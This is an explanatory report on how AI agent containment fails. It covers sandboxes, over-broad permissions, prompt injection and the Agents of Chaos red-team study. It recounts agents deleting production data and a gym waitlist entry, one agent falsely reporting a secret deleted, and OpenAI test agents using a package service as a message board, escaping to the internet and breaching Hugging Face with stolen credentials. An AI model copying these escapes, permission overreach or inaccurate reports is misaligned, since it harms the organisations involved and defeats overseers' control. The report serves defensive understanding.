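# Connecting Autonomous AI Agents to Live Tools, Networks and Critical Infrastructure: How Containment Fails and When the Damage Cannot Be Undone

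## What containment means once an AI agent is connected to live systems

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software and reads the result before choosing the next. Organisations now give such agents working credentials, internet connections and control over business software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence as well. Containment means the technical limits that should keep an agent's effects inside chosen systems. In several publicly reported cases in 2026, those limits failed and agents being tested entered the systems of real organisations. The severity of such a failure depends largely on what the agent was connected to.

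### How an agent works

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with it. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) distinguishes an agent by its loop, in which it observes, thinks, acts, and then observes what its action did. The agent's language model still produces only text, and ordinary program code runs the tools. A tool is any function an agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database, a payment service or a shell (the command line from which a user can run almost any program on a computer). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the code and tools together "scaffolding". In the cycle that *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes, the program sends the user's request to the model and checks whether the output calls for a tool. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text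 that the model reads, and calls the model again. The program repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met.

Suppose a technician asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed and to get it working. The model first outputs a request to read the backup log. The program runs the request, and the log shows that the disk is full. The model next requests a list of the largest folders, and the largest holds old archives. The model then requests that this folder be deleted, and the program deletes it, although nobody has checked whether the archives were the only copy of anything. The backup succeeds, and the agent reports that the job is finished.

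The agent used the same mechanism to read the log and delete the folder. Nothing in the bare loop marks either action as more serious, so any difference in treatment has to come from limits that people build around it. The technician also never mentioned archives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that agentic systems characteristically pursue such underspecified objectives without continuous human intervention. Some also start other agents to handle parts of the task. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a controller whose procedures run in software repositories, browsers, company systems or physical robots.

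### Three ways for containment to fail

The most familiar container is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent's code runs. A sandbox can hold copies of files instead of the originals, and it can lack outbound access, the ability to connect to other networks. Containment also includes account permissions, the firewall and the list of tools that the scaffolding offers. It fails when the agent has an effect outside the chosen set of effects, which can happen without anything breaking.

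The barrier itself sometimes breaks, because sandboxes are software and software has flaws. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of known vulnerabilities for the common sandboxing and virtualization products (virtualization runs one operating system inside another). Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in every major product they looked at within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. Their search is too old to describe products on sale now, but it shows that wide use had not made the products they checked secure.

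In other cases the barrier is missing or misconfigured. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that even an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, is harder to maintain than it looks, because developers may create unintended connections while working around a technical problem. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance lists more everyday failures: incomplete or outdated lists of permitted resources, weak separation between agents' environments, and permission checks that run only at start-up. In these cases the agent's request goes through, and the agent may have had no sign that anyone intended a limit.

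Containment can also fail through misused access, where the limits work as configured but the agent uses access granted for one purpose to do something else. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. Such an instruction can also arrive in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. The deletion is a containment failure, though the term is debatable because no technical limit failed. The organisation meant the agent to change software versions and did not mean it to touch security records, and the limits should have matched that intention. This is why the agencies insist on least privilege, the rule that an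 agent gets only the permissions its current task needs.

Real incidents do not always fit a single category. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which a user's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo it. This was partly misused access, but the booking system's time limit also failed, so a barrier must have been weak or missing as well.

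Breaking through a well-built barrier takes skill, so that danger should grow as models get better at finding software flaws. But even a mediocre agent can exceed its intended limits by accident if a barrier is missing or a permission is too broad. A stronger sandbox also doesn't help when the agent's account has too many rights on a system outside the sandbox.

### The boxed AI

Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on how to stop a confined program from leaking information. Writers on AI turned this into the idea of a "boxed" AI, a possibly superhuman system that, unlike an agent connected to live systems, runs on an isolated machine with very few ways to affect anything outside it.

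The purest form of containment is the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that even it presents considerable challenges. One is that the AI could persuade the person reading its answers to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a series of role-plays and talked people playing the gatekeeper into letting him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues cite the result and its replication by others. The evidence is thin, since every party was human and the stakes were small, but it did show that text alone can be enough to persuade a gatekeeper.

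In 2016, Babcock and colleagues pursued the more practical aim of a container in which researchers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most tasks, before anyone knew whether it was safe. They imagined an AGI whose sole objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code. A capable enough system might use such a bug to raise its score, find a further flaw in the software that runs the game, and end up running code on a server, possibly with internet access. It would not need a hostile goal to do this. They concluded from cases like this that testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

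Besides cutting the network cable, their container therefore had to close unintended channels in and out, protect the logs from tampering, carry tripwires that shut the system down if it misbehaved, make runs reproducible, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep parallel experiments from communicating. No available software met all these requirements. They also graded containment by the burden it places on the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers counts as heavy containment because, although it is effective against persuasion, it leaves the AI close to useless for most purposes.

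Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus that confinement is impossible to maintain, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". The survey also covers a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. This does not rule out containing a particular system, because the proof concerns arbitrary programs, and an engineer can refuse to run anything that is too hard to analyse. Engineers can also block a network connection without first determining whether it would do harm. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 that containment is not a long-term solution but provides the safety needed to test and develop something better.

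### Why agents do not fit in the box

All of this work assumed a system with few outputs and treated each additional one as a concession. An oracle only gives answers, and a person decides whether to act on them. An agent is meant to act directly. A company that buys one to handle procurement wants it to send emails and place orders, and would have no use for an agent confined to multiple-choice answers. Containment for an agent therefore has to leave some channels open deliberately and limit what can pass through them.

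The agent's reach is what matters then. Reach is everything the agent can affect, directly or through other systems, and it is easy to underestimate. In another imagined case from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, other agents gradually come to rely on a procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions, so its influence grows even though its permissions stay the same.

A list of an agent's tools is also a poor guide to what it can do. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) took an inventory of one coding agent from the inside. Only 30% of its tools were visible at the start of a session, but every effect was already reachable because the agent had a shell. Removing every named tool for an effect still left 5 of the 10 effects reachable through the shell, though a test of one agent and ten effects does not establish a general rate. Takashita found further support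 in a separate experiment, in which he planted eight holes in a trading application. A check that traced the paths through the application's code caught all eight, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden strings, caught two. He concludes that defenders should base containment on the paths that exist in a system, not on the behaviour they have seen so far.

### From tools to physical infrastructure

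How far those paths reach depends on the kind of connection. With tools alone, an agent can change whatever its tools touch, such as files, customer records and payments. With network access, it can also reach machines that nobody listed, including other people's. With a connection to physical infrastructure, its output can move physical objects.

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and operate physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, says OT is present in all critical infrastructures and gives examples including industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems. In a water plant, sensors report readings such as tank levels, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the pumps, valves and treatment processes in response. Staff watch the process on supervisory screens.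 The ordinary business network, with its email and planning software, is the layer above these systems.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, arranges these layers from level 0 (sensors and other field devices) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). Large language models typically work at the top levels, perhaps on data exported from lower ones, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery. An agent in a water company's office may therefore be several layers away from the pumps, but that distance protects the pumps only if the boundaries between the layers are enforced.

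Attackers targeted more than 100 US water utilities in July 2026. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes a recurring pattern of controllers wired directly to a cellular modem and left reachable from the public internet. Without a barrier there, an AI agent with outbound access could reach those controllers just as a human intruder could. CISA reported no significant disruption from the attacks, although the city of Braham, Minnesota, temporarily lost the use of its treatment plant, according to ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*.

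### Chance, reach and recovery

CISA and its partners use NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. For connected agents it helps to split the magnitude into the harm a failure does and the part of that harm which people can undo. As a rough formula:

*expected lasting harm = p × H × (1 − u)*

Here *p* is the chance that containment fails during a task, *H* is the harm a failure does, and *u* is the share of that harm that people can undo while doing so still helps. The agent's reach sets an upper limit on *H*.

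The numbers in this example are invented. One agent edits documents in a shared folder and goes out of bounds once in 100 tasks. Each failure causes 50 hours of lost work, and backups recover 98% of it, so the expected lasting harm is 0.01 × 50 × 0.02, or 0.01 hours per task. Another agent schedules equipment maintenance for a utility and goes out of bounds once in 10,000 tasks. Each failure causes 20,000 hours of lost work, and half of it is unrecoverable, so the expected lasting harm is 0.0001 × 20,000 × 0.5, or one hour per task. The utility's agent therefore does 100 times more expected lasting harm per task, even though it fails 100 times less often.

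An average like this treats frequent small losses as equal to a remote chance of one enormous loss, but few operators of a water plant would accept the second in place of the first. The quantities also depend on each other. Broad write access to a file system raises *H*, and if the backups are in the same file system, it also lowers *u*, because the agent can delete them along with the originals.

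## How tool access turns model errors into lasting changes

A mistake by an agent with tools can change a customer's account, where the same mistake by a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this action amplification, in which a minor misreading of a request can modify data, alter permissions or start an irreversible process. Whether such an error takes effect depends on the checks applied to the model's output before it changes a record.

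### From the model's text to a changed record

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent, "I was charged twice, please fix it." The model outputs a request that names the refund tool, an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet. The scaffolding then attaches a credential, a key or token that the receiving system uses to determine what the caller may do, and sends the request to the payment service. The service checks the credential, pays the refund and returns a confirmation.

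If the model picked the wrong order, all of these steps still work. The payment service can check that the credential allows refunds, but it can't check which order the customer complained about, because that information stayed in the conversation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that some other part of the system has to authorise it. In the refund example, it is hard to say who authorised the refund. The customer asked for a fix, the shop approved the refund tool months ago, and the payment service accepted the key.

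A static API key is a fixed secret that works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from one following a stranger's instructions. OAuth tokens are narrower because they let a user grant an application limited access to an account. But a token that allows sending email usually doesn't specify the recipients or the task, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

The logs have the same gap. A service that sees only a shared key can record that the shop's key refunded order 4127, but not why. Surapani and colleagues want the log to include the task behind the call, the permissions in force, the inputs and outputs, the chain of people and agents that passed the task along, and the result of any permission check. The agent should not be able to alter this log, since an attacker who took over the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Such a detailed log also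 holds a lot of personal data, which makes it a target for theft.

A check could run in the scaffolding before the request leaves, in a gateway that all of the agent's requests pass through, or in the service itself. The scaffolding has the conversation, so a check there can compare the refund with the complaint. A check in the service is harder to bypass but has less context. Surapani and colleagues found no standard that requires every call to pass through an independent control. Checking calls one at a time also misses combinations. For example, an agent may have permission to read the customer list and to send email, although nobody meant it to email the list. In the literature Surapani and colleagues reviewed, no mechanism limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what the original task requires.

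### Why agents hold more permission than the task needs

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project's code repository, which takes two read-only tools. But if the user logged in with a common type of broad token, the assistant has the run of all the user's repositories, with roughly 40 tools at its disposal, including 16 that can make changes.

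The user could have issued a narrower token, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve another repository. A token broad enough for every task the agent might be given allows more than almost any single task needs. Excess permissions also long predate agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

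In practice, users approve nearly everything, which weakens the obvious safeguard of asking them to approve each extension. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Even so, a bad request arrives in a long run of good ones, and the user reviewing it is used to clicking yes.

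An agent's permissions can also grow without review. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Its code hasn't changed, but it can now do far more than anyone reviewed. Ready-made add-ons can also give an agent capabilities it doesn't need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590, almost one in ten, contained actions beyond what their tasks required.

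Excess permissions would matter less if agents did not use them. In a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites the ToolPrivBench benchmark, in which models did this more often after a temporary failure. This is a problem because a temporary failure is also when the agent knows least about the state of the system it is changing.

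### How an outsider can direct an agent's permissions

Prompt injection gives anyone who can put text in front of the agent access to these spare permissions. A model receives its owner's instructions and the email it has been asked to summarise as one stream of text, and current systems do not reliably tell the two apart. Kasneci and Kasneci see this as a failure of instruction authority more than a security bug, because the system has no stable way to determine whose instructions to follow.

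In what computer scientists have long called the "confused deputy" problem, someone who lacks certain permissions tricks a program that has them into using them. Surapani and colleagues describe injection as a variant in which untrusted text causes a program to act with the user's authority. The attacker never has to log in. The resulting request carries a genuine credential, so the receiving service has no reason to refuse it.

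Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent had access to private data, read untrusted text and could communicate externally, a combination often called the "lethal trifecta". An access token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed the instruction.

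### What tools developers offer to agents

If agents could mostly just read data, injection and error would mainly threaten confidentiality. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the best available picture of how far agents have moved beyond reading. It covers tools published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside systems. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools.

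Stein collected candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a public registry. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates, which had 177,436 tools in total. A language model sorted the tools into three classes: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. To check the classification, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

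Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to govern with rules based on their names, because the same click can open a file or submit a payment.

Most action tools served work that Stein rates as medium-stakes, such as administering computer systems. The rating comes from a US survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people, money or their employer's reputation. Some tools managed medication, filed taxes or navigated drones, but even in high-stakes occupations the tools usually handled the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, could process images but could not authorise prescriptions. Finance was the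 exception, with more action tools than its stakes would predict. The number of servers with a payment tool rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, slightly less than the 36-fold growth in public tools overall.

The usage percentages are less precise than they look. Download counts existed for only 3,854 servers, and they record installations, so a developer who tried a server once counts as a user. Stein also had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. The data exclude companies' private tools. The most important limitation for assessing lasting damage is that the action class combines reversible actions, such as editing a file with a saved history, with irreversible ones, such as transferring cryptocurrency. Stein suggests that later work should separate actions by how reversible they are.

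### *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how six agents in a live laboratory used their tools when people interfered, which tool counts reveal little about. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, files and scheduled tasks. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, storage that persisted between sessions, an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. They had unrestricted shell access, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

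Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, often while posing as strangers with no authority over them. Many of the requests in the eleven resulting case studies were simple. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine of them, after he claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole message.

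In other cases the agents damaged the systems they worked on. A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed wiping its own email set-up and did so once the researcher approved. Its owner had to reinstall the set-up. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. In a separate test, a researcher changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and opened a new private chat. The agent took the name as proof of identity, deleted its memory and configuration files on request, and accepted a change of administrator. It had spotted the same trick earlier in a channel where it could see the previous conversation.

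A researcher used a shared document to carry out a prompt injection. The researcher persuaded an agent to adopt the document as a "constitution" of rules, and the agent linked to it from its memory while the researcher could still edit it. Later edits led the agent to remove people from the chat server and try to persuade other agents to shut down. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

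The agents did resist many attempts to manipulate them. One rejected fake administrator commands and instructions hidden in images and encoded text. Another refused to forge an email's sender, even after several rewordings of the request. The agent that had disclosed private emails refused to alter them, although it was technically able to. Even so, Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural problem because the model receives instructions and data in the same form.

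The study does not measure how often these failures happen. The researchers wanted to show that they can happen, which takes only one example, and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also had full shell access, which is unusually permissive, and ran on software so unreliable that scheduled tasks often failed to run. A company with tighter permissions should expect fewer of these failures, but the study does not show how many fewer.

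### Two accidents in ordinary use

In the Australian gym case, a man the press calls Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up the waiting list, according to Information Age. Although nobody was trying to trick it, the agent tried cancelling the place of the person at the top. The cancellation went through, Andrew moved from fourth to third, and the agent could not reverse the change.

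The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the gym's booking software checked who was making a booking or joining a queue, but not who was cancelling. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the waitlist but could not put them back. The person would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, and apparently nobody told them they had lost their place.

The Australian Signals Directorate issued a warning about the case on 11 August (ASD, 2026). It described the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an AI system technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The story calls for some caution because it rests heavily on the account of Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and the software company would not discuss the details. Still, the mechanism is plausible because it involves two ordinary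 problems, a missing check and a request that never specified what the agent should leave alone.

The loss of production data at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, is better documented because both sides published accounts. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), says that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live customer database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

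Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. He blames Railway, the hosting company, for offering no way to limit a token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. They agree that Railway's system received a valid token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation, although the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

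Crane's post also reproduces a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes such explanations afterwards, on request, from the same conversation. But it confirms that a written rule against destructive commands was in place and did not stop the agent.

When Crane wrote, some 30 hours after the deletion, his only backup was three months old, and he believed everything since was lost. Railway later recovered the full database, according to Abdelwahab. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that its 48-hour undo period now also applied to deletions requested by software. The recovery came too late to help on the Saturday when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

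In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes how a coding agent wiped the live systems of his course platform in February 2026, including two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, helped him restore the data in about 24 hours. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

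### The same mistake under three permissions

In an invented example, a vet's practice asks its agent to remove duplicate patient records. The model selects 60 records, but twelve of them are for separate animals that share a name and an owner's surname with another patient. Staff discover each error only when the animal comes in, at a rate of one animal every five days.

With read-only permission, the agent can only list the 60 records. The practice still has all its data, and a receptionist who knows the animals may spot the errors. If she trusts the list and deletes everything on it, she does the damage herself, so the protection depends on how well she checks the list.

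If the agent has permission to make reversible changes, it moves the records to an archive, where staff can restore them for 30 days. Six of the twelve animals come in during that time. If staff treat each missing record as a separate glitch, they restore those six records and lose the other six.

If the agent has permission to delete, it removes the records outright, and the practice has to rely on its backups, which it keeps for 14 days. Only two of the animals come in before the last good backup expires, so the other ten histories are lost. If the agent's account can also access the backups, the practice could lose all twelve.

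With a log of the agent's actions, staff who discover the first error on day five can find all 60 records and restore the twelve wrongly removed ones from the archive or a surviving backup. But a vaccination reminder due on day three will already have been missed. Read-only permission doesn't prevent all lasting harm either, because an agent that can read the records and answer messages can still disclose a record to the wrong person.

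## How network connections carry an agent past its boundary

Permissions limit what an agent can do inside a system it already uses, while network connections determine which other systems it can reach. Connections are harder to judge than permissions because an agent can also use those of any machine that acts on its requests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared a service that did.

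### Reaching the internet without a connection to it

Most software depends on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public websites. An agent that writes code needs them too. A company that wants to keep the agent off the internet can run a package service, an internal server that fetches packages from outside and supplies copies. In this drawing of the set-up, each arrow points from a system that can send requests to the system that receives them.

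```
sandbox 1 ----> package service - - - -> public internet ----> another firm's server
                  ^         |
                  |         v
sandbox 2 --------+      log store
```

Suppose the dashed link does not exist yet, and staff load packages onto the service by hand. An agent in sandbox 1 can reach the package service and, through it, the log store. To save work, staff then let the service fetch packages itself, which adds the dashed link. The agent now has a possible path to four systems instead of two, and one of them belongs to another firm. Because nobody changed the sandbox, an inspector who checks its firewall will still correctly report that the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet.

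An arrow doesn't guarantee that the agent can get through. The package service should fetch only packages, and only from approved sites, so the agent gets out only if it can make the service send some other request. The boundary around the sandbox is therefore only as strong as the package service's checks.

The agents in the two sandboxes may be able to communicate even though the drawing has no arrow between them. If both can write to the package service and read what is stored there, they can leave messages for each other.

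### What an inspection misses

Takashita measured how far an inspection can mislead a defender when network links come and go. The defender wants to keep two groups of computers apart. The *instantaneous cut* is the number of links between the groups at the moment the defender looks. The *temporal cut* is the number of different links that join the groups at any time over a longer period. A defender who doesn't know when each link will be on has to permanently block all the links counted in the temporal cut. The two numbers are equal in a network that never changes.

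His smallest example has four computers, with A and B in one group and C and D in the other. At even steps, the links A–B and C–D are on. At odd steps, A–C and B–D are on. A defender who looks at an even step counts no links between the groups (an instantaneous cut of zero) and blocks nothing. But the temporal cut is two, and a message can travel from A to B at that step and from B to D at the next.

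In the general case, let *a* be the number of links between the groups that are always on, and *r* the number that are on during only one step of a repeating cycle of *T* steps. A single look usually shows only *a* links, so the defender underestimates the task by this factor:

*links to block ÷ links seen = (a + r) ÷ a*

Takashita simulated a network of 16,384 computers with a cycle of 14 steps, in which two permanent links and 8,192 temporary ones connected the two halves. A defender would typically see 2 links but need to block 8,194. Watching for longer helps only in proportion, since a defender who watches *w* steps in a row of a *T*-step cycle catches the temporary links with probability *w* ÷ *T*. Knowing the schedule helps much more, because the defender can then block each link only while it is on, but this protection fails completely if the defender's clock is a single step slow.

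The factor of 4,097 comes from a network designed to rotate its links, and ordinary networks are much more stable. Takashita checked this on historical records of connections between the networks that make up the internet. After he removed the effect of growth, the number of links to block over two years was at most 2.0 times the number in a single snapshot in 1997–2000, and at most 1.6 times in 2024–2026. A single inspection therefore gives roughly the right count for a network that changes slowly and for reasons unrelated to the defender.

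An agent weakens that assumption because it can sometimes choose when a link opens. If the adversary picks the moment after the defender has stopped watching, any watch shorter than the full cycle gives no protection, according to Takashita's calculation. A package service connects to the outside when a request arrives, so a week of ordinary traffic is poor evidence of where it could connect.

Lists of forbidden actions go out of date in a similar way. In the trading application where Takashita planted eight holes, the old check searched for the forbidden name "place_order", which did not appear in the code. The functions that placed and sold orders had other names, which appeared four and eleven times but weren't on any list.

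Takashita's path-tracing check caught all eight holes, but it depends on a complete map of the paths. When he ran the tracer on a second application, it found only three of the 11 entry points that led to dangerous functions, because it could not follow two features that the first application had never used. He wrote both applications himself, and he acknowledges that nobody else has yet tried to refute the argument.

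### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a layout much like the one in the drawing. Each agent run had its own sandbox with a shell and a way to install packages. Some runs could also view web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Packages came from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential.

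The trouble began during training, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that referred to Google Drive files it could not open. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get online through Artifactory, a package service. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board.

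The agents did not need to break anything to do this, because the shared credential allowed them to write and no boundary separated the sandboxes. On 26 May, agents broke the boundary between Artifactory and the internet by using a flaw in the service to reach outside sites, partly with the help of information from the board. On 26 June, agents broke the boundary between ordinary users and administrators inside Artifactory. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

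Heavy use by the agents took Artifactory down late on 4 July. Staff had let one earlier warning pass without stopping the tests. After the outage, they found the unauthorised administrator access and rebuilt the service. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. The tests resumed on 7 July.

These measures closed routes that agents had already used, but the service kept its link to the outside. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI attributes this escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for an Artifactory update list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Blocking the routes already known was therefore unlikely to contain the agents.

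On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as intended. The agent then went through Artifactory instead. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, which gave them a more convenient base on the internet. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

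### From one worker to administrator access

The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. They entered through its dataset workers, the programs that process files uploaded by users. They gained further access by crossing a series of boundaries, which the table lists with times from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | Boundary | Why it gave way | What the agents gained |
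|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Login to user accounts | A public dataset contained 14 working user credentials | The ability to upload files as those users |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Separation between uploaded data and the worker that processes it | A flaw in the processing software | Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The same separation | A second flaw in the processing software | The ability to run their own commands on a worker |
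| 11 July, evening | Separation between a worker and its host machine | The worker's access extended to a more privileged program | Full control of the host machine |
| Around midnight | Separation between a worker and its cluster, a group of machines managed together | The worker's account could read a secret used to manage access to clusters | An administrator's view of one cluster and, early on 12 July, a privileged program in another |
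| 12 July, 22:59 | The company's private network | A stolen key let an outside machine join | A route to private source code |

The agents went from running code on one worker to administrator and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers in total, but that count overstates the breadth of the intrusion in one respect, because they could reuse the same flaw on worker after worker. Their moves from a worker to its cluster and then to the private network were more serious, and they made them largely with credentials exposed in earlier steps. A worker that processes uploaded files had no obvious need for a secret that opens other clusters, so narrower permissions might have stopped the spread even after the agents exploited the first flaw.

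In Takashita's inventory, half of the effects he examined were out of the shell's reach only because it lacked the necessary credentials. That protection can disappear as soon as an agent finds a credential elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in the public dataset.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they placed in public datasets. On 13 July they also changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge new code, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and states that the company's container images and published packages were clean. The agents had gained enough control to alter production machines, so the limited damage does not prove that a barrier protected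 everything else.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but key material from their activity remained in Artifactory's storage. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Takashita's inventory of his coding agent suggests why cutting the network alone would not prevent this. The agent had six kinds of action whose effects would outlast a reset of its memory, such as saving to a code repository or scheduling a later session, and removing its network tools would have blocked none of them.

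### How discoveries spread between agents

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

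The July board started with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It noticed it could create folders in Artifactory's storage and wrote a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

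A shared board makes a large failure more likely. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way through a barrier. If they cannot communicate, on average one gets through. If they share a board, there is a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance that at least one finds a way through, and then all 1,000 can use it. The expected number that get through rises from 1 to about 630. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agents search independently and that one discovery works for all of them, but it shows why testing a single agent can badly underestimate the danger from many.

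Something similar happened on 11 July, when one agent found the first flaw in Hugging Face's workers and another reproduced the method and posted it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents divided up the work, and some took on assigning tasks. One of these coordinators sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods.

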